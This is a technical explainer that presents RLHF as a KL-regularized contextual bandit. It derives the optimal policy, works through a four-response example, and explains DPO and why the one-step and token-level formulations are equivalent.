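# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a contextual bandit: the one-step model of prompts and responses, and its limits

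## Preference fine-tuning and the idea of a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same request, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. Researchers usually describe that last stage as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a learner sees some information, takes one action, receives a reward, and then starts again with a new case. For a language model, the information is the prompt (the text the model receives), the action is the whole response, and the reward is the score.

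This one-step view keeps the mathematics short, but it leaves out that some parts of a long response are better than others, that a conversation has later turns, that a model that runs a program gets the output back, and that users change their behaviour after reading an answer. How much these omissions matter depends on what the training method does and on what a bandit problem assumes.

### Tokens and responses

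Language models handle text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation stops when the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

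The probability of a complete response y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A model asked for the capital of France might give "It" a probability of 0.3 as the first token, then "is" 0.9, "Paris" 0.8, and the end token 0.5. The response "It is Paris" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.11. Training programs use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

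In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. A language model computes probabilities only for the next token, but the product above turns these into a policy over whole responses, written π(y|x). We can therefore treat a response as a single action.

### The training pipeline

The best-known account of the full procedure is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next token of internet text, and turned it into a family of models called InstructGPT.

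The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already follows instructions to some degree and is the starting point for the later stages.

In the second stage, the contractors judged responses instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 comparisons. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the data contain real disagreement as well as information about quality.

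Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on these pairs: a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of application for such methods. In the form given in the documentation of VSNi, which maintains the Genstat statistics package, each object i has an ability τᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is τᵢ/(τᵢ + τⱼ). Writing the reward as the logarithm of the ability gives the version that RLHF uses:

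P(y_A preferred to y_B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B)]))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The odds that A is preferred to B are then e¹, or about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. If the scores differed by 3, the probability would be about 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the observed preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, the training step lowers A's score and raises B's.

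The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would predict the same choices as 2 and 1. Because the comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several motivations for the model and adds a formal one, which is that under plausible constraints it maximises an explicit measure of simplicity among models of paired comparison. That is a good reason to start with Bradley–Terry, but it isn't evidence that human preferences between long texts follow it.

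The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), and the reward model scores them. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring responses more probable, while a penalty keeps it close to its supervised starting point. On held-out prompts, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

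Training has since come to involve more stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training. These rounds often include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and developers sometimes train separate specialist models and merge their skills at the end. Learning from comparisons through a reward model is still part of the process.

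### Bandits, duels and Markov decision processes

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and on each round pulls one arm and sees what it pays. A commuter in a new city with three routes to work has the same problem. Each morning she picks a route and learns how long it took, but not how long the other two would have taken that day. She has to balance exploration (trying routes she knows little about) against exploitation (taking the route that has been fastest so far).

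In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before choosing. The commuter, for example, sees the weather and the day of the week, and the best route may depend on both. *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information* (Langford and Zhang, 2007) defines the problem using a fixed joint probability distribution over a context x and the rewards r₁ to r_k of k arms. Each round uses a fresh sample from that distribution. The learner sees x, picks one arm a, and sees only that arm's reward, r_a. Performance is the total reward, and regret is the shortfall against the best rule in a given set of rules for choosing an arm from the context.

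That definition assumes that the action does not affect the next context, and the rest of the subject depends on this assumption. Tomorrow's weather comes from the same distribution whichever road the commuter takes today. She may well behave differently tomorrow because she has learned something about the roads, but today's choice does not affect the situations she will meet.

Suppose she drives instead, and the fuel gauge is among the things she checks each morning. Taking the long route today leaves less petrol tomorrow, so today's action changes tomorrow's context and the problem is no longer a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit with known rewards, taking the best immediate reward on every round is also the best long-run plan. When actions affect later contexts, a worse result today may be worth accepting if it puts her in a better position tomorrow.

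A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for that second kind of problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition rule p(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The learner tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the temperature a few minutes later depends on that action.

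A contextual bandit is a Markov decision process (MDP) in which every episode lasts one step. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) write in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that bandit algorithms are simpler, need less computation and are easier to control because they work with immediate feedback instead of long chains of state transitions.

The dueling bandit changes only the feedback. An optician who asks "is it clearer with the first lens or the second?" learns which lens the patient prefers but gets no score for either. In *The K-armed dueling bandits problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2012) defined a problem in which the learner chooses two actions and observes a noisy signal of which is better. They had in mind applications where absolute rewards have no natural scale, such as the taste of food or the quality of a page of search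 results.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context that the learner sees before choosing the pair of actions to compare. A search engine, for instance, can mix two candidate rankings of documents for one query and infer from the user's response which ranking the user prefers.

In RLHF, a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained on these comparisons assigns each response a numerical reward, and the reinforcement learning stage uses only those rewards, as an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm would.

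Converting preferences into scores can lose information. Dudík and colleagues assume almost nothing about which action beats which, and they point out that a population's preferences need not be transitive even when each person's are. For example, one labeller might rank three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three labellers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these data gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the labellers actually split two to one.

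Without a common scale, there may be no best action. Dudík and colleagues instead use what they call a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that has at least an even chance of winning a duel against any other policy. Such a policy always exists, and in the example it picks each response a third of the time. The usual RLHF pipeline gives up this generality to get a single score that an optimiser can maximise.

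### From advertisements to translations

Langford and Zhang had advertising in mind, where the context is the page a visitor opens, the arms are the available advertisements, and the reward is the revenue from a click. Visits come from a distribution that the advertiser does not control, so the independence assumption is at least reasonable there.

Their algorithm, Epoch-Greedy, alternates between single rounds of exploration, when it picks an arm uniformly at random, and stretches when it uses the best rule found so far. For m candidate rules and k arms, its regret after T rounds is at most on the order of T^(2/3) (k ln m)^(1/3). This bound depends on the number of rules only through a logarithm, so the set of rules can be very large, but it grows with the cube root of the number of arms, which the algorithm explores at random.

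Neither feature carries over directly to language. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) estimate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs for a twenty-token sentence, and the learner can test only one of them. With k this large, the bound above guarantees nothing, and a string of tokens drawn uniformly at random is gibberish.

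Machine translation researchers got around this problem by starting with a system that could already translate and sampling from it instead of from all possible strings. Exploration then stays among plausible sentences. Because the network shares its parameters across sentences, a score for one translation also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

The early work called this bandit structured prediction. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a system using a measure of how bad its own translations were, without giving it correct translations. They derived the measure from BLEU, an automatic score for the overlap between a translation and a human reference. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied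 the idea to neural networks. They describe the earlier approach as reinforcement learning in "one-state Markov decision processes", which is the one-step view.

Their experiment started with a French-to-English system trained on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. For each French sentence, the system sampled one translation, received one score and adjusted its parameters. The best variants gained 4.08 BLEU points on news and 5.89 on the talks. The same kind of starting system gained about 6.1 points on news when the researchers trained it on reference translations, so training on one score per sentence achieved roughly two thirds of the gain from full supervision there.

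Kreutzer and colleagues also tried a version that learned from preferences between two translations. It learned much faster but improved far less, by at most 1.79 points on news and by no significant amount on the talks. This is weak evidence about learning from comparisons in general, because the second translation in each pair was a sample much like the first, except for one deliberately unlikely word.

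In these experiments, a program computed the scores from hidden reference translations, so the feedback was far more consistent than human ratings. To address this weakness, Nguyen and colleagues distorted their simulated ratings to resemble human ones, making them coarser, noisier, or systematically harsh. Without distortion, a single pass over the training sentences raised average sentence-level BLEU by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English. Noise as large as that in real ratings cut the gains by about 30%, and even scores of only 0 or 1 raised BLEU by at least a point.

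These figures are encouraging, but more than 95% of the sentences used for bandit training had already appeared in the supervised training, so the sentence-level gains mostly come from better use of text the system had already seen. On unseen text, the gains were 1.82 and 0.86 points.

Nguyen and colleagues described the bandit protocol in the terms RLHF would inherit, in which the system receives a context, produces one output, and gets a reward. They noted that such a system learns how good its translation was, but not where the mistakes are or what a correct version looks like. The same paper also described generation as an MDP in which every word is an action, and its algorithm estimated the expected reward at each point of the unfinished translation. The paper thus used both descriptions for one task, five years before InstructGPT.

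Ouyang and colleagues applied the bandit vocabulary to a much wider range of requests. Their training environment, which they call "a bandit environment", presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns a reward that the reward model computes, and ends the episode. The prompts are stored requests that customers had submitted to earlier versions of the model, so a response cannot influence which prompt comes next. Within this one-step environment, however, the team applied the penalty for drifting from the supervised model at each token, and PPO used a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come.

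## The one-step model stated in full

To turn OpenAI's bandit environment into a mathematical problem, we have to specify where prompts come from, which responses are possible, what the score depends on and what counts as the best policy. This problem has an exact solution that can be written in one line.

### The objective

Write D for the distribution of prompts. Each episode starts with an independent draw x from D. The set of responses contains every string of tokens up to the length limit. The reward r(x, y) is one number for each pair of prompt and response, and the policy π(y|x) gives the probability of each response to each prompt. A second policy, the reference policy π_ref(y|x), stays frozen and is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

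J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where E stands for the average over prompts from D and responses from π, and β is a positive number. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

For each response, the logarithm measures how much more probable the trained policy makes it than the reference policy does, and the sum averages this over the trained policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of log 4, or 1.39, if the reference policy gives that response a quarter of the time, and 6.9 if the reference policy gives it one time in a thousand.

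The penalty is needed because the reward comes from a network trained on a limited set of comparisons. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, point out that human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible interactions, and that a policy trained to maximize the learned reward without a penalty may, for example, fill its answers with bold type and emoji. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could end up giving only a single high-scoring answer.

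Apart from the penalty, this is the textbook contextual bandit. The same objective applies when a program checks the answer and no human preferences are involved. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the two cases as differing only in where r comes from.

### The optimal policy

The policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so the objective is an average over prompts, and we can solve for each prompt separately. This assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to one prompt without changing those for another. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so improving its responses to one prompt may worsen its responses to another.

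For one prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Take −β outside the sum, and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β) so that the two terms merge:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is now the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't generally add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Their sum is the partition function,

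Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replace the denominator in J(π) with Z π*(y). The factor Z contributes the same log Z for every response, and the probabilities π(y) sum to one, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical (Gibbs' inequality). Therefore π* is the unique best policy, and its value is β log Z. With the prompt written explicitly, π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and the value for that prompt is β log Z(x).

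Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation and credit the result to earlier work. The last line also implies that any other policy π falls short of π* by β KL(π ‖ π*). *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on this identity.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output as it generates, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. The derivation shows that, at the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise the objective.

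The reference policy can also be read statistically as a prior belief, and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If two responses have the same reward and one starts out twice as probable as the other, it also ends up twice as probable.

The formula uses the KL divergence of the whole response. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) explains that this equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a penalty applied at each token can add up to the right amount. Some training programs divide the sum by the length of the response. Because length varies between responses, this changes the objective, and the formula is then only an approximate guide.

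### Four responses

A small example shows how the formula works. Suppose a language has two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. There is one prompt, and the reference policy gives each of the four possible responses a probability of 0.25. Let β be 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Reference × exp(r) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.072 |
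| AB | 0.25 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 0.534 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.197 |
| BB | 0.25 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.197 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 3.456, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 1 under the reference policy to 1.462. The KL divergence is 0.222, so the objective is 1.462 − 0.222 = 1.240, which equals log Z, as derived.

The reward minus the penalty is also the same for every response. AB has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(0.534/0.25) = 0.760, which leaves 1.240. AA has a reward of 0, but it is less likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, so its penalty is −1.240, which also leaves 1.240.

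A policy that always gives AB earns the full reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference policy is 1.386. Its objective is therefore 0.614, which is lower than the reference policy's. At this β, the best policy still gives the worst response about 7% of the time.

A smaller β makes departures cheaper:

| β | AA | AB | BA | BB | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.276 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 1.050 | 0.002 |
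| 1 | 0.072 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 1.462 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.762 | 0.656 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 1.385 |

The entries in the last row are rounded, and no response ever has a probability of exactly zero. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.30 to the expected reward and roughly triples the divergence.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much we trust the reward. Suppose the reward model is wrong about AB, and people would actually give it 0. The reference policy then has a true expected reward of 0.5. The optimal policy's is 0.39 at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 0.5 and almost 0 at β = 0.1, even though its measured reward keeps rising as β falls.

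Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so halving β has the same effect on the policy as doubling every reward. A value of β therefore means little unless you know the scale of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarisation, and neither value would have the same effect with a reward model on a different scale.

The penalty also limits how much the probability of any single response can change. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal probability of a response differs from its reference probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β) in either direction. With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a response that the reference policy gives once in a trillion times would appear at most about once in 45 million times under the optimal policy.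 If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats the formula as an idealised calculation that explains the objective, not as an instruction to list all the responses.

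Rejection sampling can sample from π* without knowing Z. It draws a response from the reference policy, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. In the example with β = 1, it keeps AB every time, BA and BB 37% of the time and AA 14% of the time, so it keeps nearly half of all draws. When good responses are rare and β is small, it rejects almost every draw. PPO avoids these rejected draws by gradually adjusting the policy to increase the objective.

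Rafailov and colleagues found another way round the sum, which they call direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So if π* is the optimal policy for some reward, we can read the reward off the policy, except for the unknown term β log Z(x). That term is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When we subtract, it cancels:

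r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. DPO puts it into the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π*. If a labeller preferred y_w to y_l, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

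where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training lowers this loss over a fixed set of comparisons. It needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses from the policy.

Suppose a labeller in the four-response example preferred AB to BA. Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability of that preference is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. At the optimal policy, the two terms are 0.760 and −0.240. Their difference equals the true reward difference of 1, and the loss is 0.31.

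Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is weighted by the probability, under the current policy, that a labeller would make the opposite choice. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% of them prefer AB to BA. At the optimum, their comparisons raise the probability of AB with a weight of 0.27, comparisons from the other 27% lower it with a weight of 0.73, and the two effects cancel.

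Any reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels, as Z(x) does. Suppose the reward model scores answers to cooking questions three points higher than equally good answers to tax questions. Adding an amount f(x) to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies both Z(x) and each exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β), so π* does not change. The predicted preferences stay the same too, since they depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such an f(x). They prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], provided that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. In the example, that member gives AA, AB, BA and BB the rewards −1.240, 0.760, −0.240 and −0.240, which are the original four minus log Z. A reward written in terms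 of a policy can therefore produce any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could.

This proof concerns the exact optimum, which a finite set of comparisons can leave undetermined. If the data compare only AB with BA, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A policy that gives AB 5%, BA 1.84% and AA 90% has the same loss as π*, although AA is the worst response. PPO samples from the current policy, so a drift towards AA would appear in its samples and incur the penalty. Lambert describes a milder form of the problem with DPO in practice, where training lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair and the lost probability may go to text outside the data. He adds that the practical impact is not well known.

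Experiments also show that methods with the same objective can get different results. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Three years later, Lambert reported that several newer comparisons had found reinforcement learning methods slightly better. The formula gives the target for both methods, but how close each gets depends on data and optimisation.

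### Differences from a textbook bandit

A textbook bandit has a short list of actions with no internal structure. In RLHF the actions are responses, and there are far too many to try them all. But two responses that differ only by a comma usually deserve similar scores, so a learner can generalise from the few it tries.

The reward is also much easier to get. The commuter sees the result of one route a day, but a reward model can score any response to any prompt, so a training program can score a hundred different answers to the same prompt. Once the reward model exists, r is a known function, and finding the best policy is a problem of computation. Zhao and colleagues make this explicit by assuming a "planning oracle", a procedure that takes a reward function and returns π*. People's preferences among responses are still unknown, and learning them takes new comparisons. The reward model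 only approximates those preferences, and querying it more often does not correct its mistakes.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find the bandit framing appealing mainly because there are no environment dynamics to explore. A one-step learner has no next state to learn about, unlike a robot that has to find out what happens when it pushes a door.

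A third difference is the starting point. In Lambert's comparison, a standard reinforcement learning policy starts from random parameters, while RLHF starts from a pretrained language model. Besides saving time, the pretrained model affects which policy is optimal, because it appears in the objective as π_ref. In an ordinary bandit with known rewards, a policy that always takes a single best action can be optimal. With the penalty, the optimal policy is random and gives nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference policy.

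RLHF also often measures success differently from textbook bandit problems. Textbook bandit algorithms are designed to keep regret low while they learn, since every bad advertisement loses a click. In RLHF, usually only the reward model sees a bad response during training, so the final policy matters most.

### The premises

The model rests on five premises, each of which can fail while the others hold.

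1. Prompts come from a fixed distribution that the policy does not affect. Test case: a homework assistant hands out finished answers, and a month later its users have stopped asking for explanations.
2. The response is one indivisible action. Test case: a forty-line proof has a mistake in line 23, and the whole proof receives a single score.
3. The reward depends only on the prompt and the whole response. Test case: a joke delights one user and bores another who heard it yesterday, although their prompts are identical.
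4. Nothing after the response matters. Test case: a model asks a clarifying question, which looks less useful than an immediate answer until the user replies.
5. The standard of judgement stays fixed. Test case: labellers who liked long, enthusiastic answers in January find them tiresome by June.

In the derivation, Premise 1 let us solve for each prompt separately. It is also why a reward that depends only on the prompt has no effect. If responses could influence what people ask next, the three extra points for cooking questions would matter, because a policy could raise its total reward by steering users from tax to cooking.

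Premise 2 lets the sum run over whole responses, each with one probability and one reward. Premises 3, 4 and 5 allow the reward to be a function of x and y alone, without a user's history, later events or the date as inputs.

Sometimes we can make a premise hold by putting more into the prompt. If the prompt includes yesterday's conversation, the reward can take account of the old joke, and premise 3 holds again. But yesterday's conversation contains the model's own earlier responses, so the policy affects its prompts and premise 1 fails. A fixed dataset hides this problem. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in a pair of alternative responses. The earlier turns are already recorded, so the new policy can't change them.

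The one-step model does not assume that the reward is correct. If a reward model overrates emoji, the one-step problem is still well defined, but its optimal policy overuses emoji.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is also separate, because models with many steps make it too. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies it to sequences of actions by adding up the reward at each step and comparing the totals. Suppose a robot makes two attempts at a task, with step rewards of 0, 0 and 2 in the first and 1, 0 and 0 in the second. The totals are 2 and 1, so the formula predicts that a judge prefers the first attempt with probability 0.73, the same as for two responses with scores of 2 and 1.

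One-step models can also drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. Wu and colleagues keep the contextual bandit and the KL penalty but allow any preference probability for each pair of responses, including cycles. They look for the equivalent of a von Neumann winner when both competing policies are penalized for departing from the reference policy. For the earlier cycle of three labellers, the solution is still an even split among the responses if the reference policy treats them equally. In general, the solution still has the form of a reference probability multiplied by an exponential factor, although no reward function produced the preferences.

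## When the one-step and token-by-token models are the same problem

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the reward model scored whole responses, while the KL penalty and the value function applied to each token. OpenAI could combine the two because, for ordinary text generation, the one-step and token-by-token models are the same problem. Every policy has the same value in both, so the best policy is also the same. This equivalence depends on a few conditions, which can fail when the model uses a search engine or talks with a second speaker.

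### The token-level MDP

The token-level MDP treats each token as a separate action. Its parts are:

- The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens so far, (x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).
- The action is the next token, y_t.
- The transition appends that token to the text with certainty.
- The learned reward r(x, y) arrives with the end token, and every earlier token earns zero.
- There is no discounting, so a reward counts the same however late it arrives.

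The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard formulation. According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), PPO also treats the problem this way, with the KL penalty added at every token.

This MDP has two unusual properties, and most of what follows depends on them. First, each action fully determines the next state. Adding "Paris" to a text always produces that text followed by "Paris", whereas switching on a heater doesn't determine exactly what the temperature will be in five minutes. Once the prompt has arrived, the only randomness therefore comes from the policy's own sampling. Second, the text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, and exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

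### Probabilities, penalties and gradients

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a token-level policy determines a response-level policy. The reverse is also true. Given any probabilities for complete responses, the probability of the next token is

π(y_t|s_t) = (probability of all responses that begin y₁ … y_t) / (probability of all responses that begin y₁ … y_{t−1})

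In the four-response example, the optimal policy gives AA probability 0.072 and AB probability 0.534. The first token is therefore A with probability about 0.607, and after A the next token is B with probability 0.534/0.607, or 0.88. Each policy over whole responses corresponds to exactly one token-level policy, except that token-level policies can also differ in what they would do after text they have zero probability of generating.

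The one-step and token-by-token models are the same problem only if the language model can read the whole text so far. Yang and colleagues note that developers often cut long contexts to a fixed window, and the next token can't depend on text outside it.

The penalties agree as well. Taking logarithms gives

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)]

Averaging the left-hand side over the policy's responses gives the KL divergence of whole responses. On the right, take one position t and hold the text before it fixed. Averaging over the next token gives the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities. Adding up the positions gives

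KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = E[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t))]

where the average is over texts that the trained policy writes. In the example with β = 1, the divergence at the first token is 0.023. At the second token it is 0.328 after A and zero after B. The expected sum is 0.023 + 0.607 × 0.328, or 0.222, which is the divergence we found for whole responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, write the training objective in both forms, joined by an equals sign.

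Because the divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, it grows with length if the divergence per token stays the same, as the blog post *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* points out. At 0.01 per token, it is 1 for a 100-token response and 5 for a 500-token one. The same β therefore limits each token of a long response more tightly.

That settles the objective, since the reward is the same number in both models. The remaining question is whether training takes the same steps. The simplest method, REINFORCE, samples a response and multiplies its reward by the gradient of its log-probability. Ahmadian and colleagues write this for whole responses as

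E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

where R is the learned reward minus the penalty and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Because the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so is its gradient:

∇ log π(y|x) = Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t|s_t)

Raising the log-probability of a response with weight R is therefore the same as raising the log-probability of each of its tokens with weight R. Suppose training starts from the reference policy, so the penalty is still zero. The first sample is AB, which gets a reward of 2, and each token had a probability of 0.5. The derivative of each token's log-probability with respect to its logit (the raw score that the network turns into a probability) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Whether we treat AB as one action or two, the update raises the logit of A at the start and the logit of B after A by 2 × 0.5 = 1 each, multiplied by the learning rate.

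Token-level programs often weight each token only by the rewards and penalties that come after it. A token can't change earlier penalties, so leaving them out changes the gradient estimate from a single sample but not the average gradient. Algorithms that clip or rescale tokens separately can differ more from those that handle whole responses.

### The four responses, one token at a time

We can also solve the example directly in the token-level MDP, by working backwards from the end. Define the soft value V(s) as the highest expected reward, minus penalty, that a policy can still get from text s. For a finished response, it is just the reward. For an unfinished one, the choice of the next token is a small one-step problem, in which the value of the resulting text takes the place of the reward. The formulas for the one-step model then give

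V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V(sa)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([V(sa) − V(s)]/β)

where sa is the text s with token a added.

The text A can become AA, with a reward of 0, or AB, with a reward of 2. With β = 1, its soft value is log(0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e²), which is 1.434. Both continuations of B have a reward of 1, so its soft value is 1. The soft value at the start is log(0.5 × e^1.434 + 0.5 × e¹), which is 1.240.

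| Text so far | Soft value | Optimal probability that A comes next | Optimal probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.240 | 0.607 | 0.393 |
| A | 1.434 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.607 × 0.119 = 0.072 for AA, 0.607 × 0.881 = 0.534 for AB, and 0.393 × 0.5 = 0.197 for each of BA and BB. These match the probabilities from the response-level model, and the value at the start is log Z.

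The agreement isn't a coincidence of small numbers. When we multiply the token probabilities of any response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign inside the exponential. Only the final reward and the value of the prompt are left:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp([r(x, y) − V(x)]/β)

Probabilities have to sum to one, so V(x) must equal β log Z(x). But the token-level solution is no easier to compute, because the soft value of an unfinished text involves a sum over all its possible continuations.

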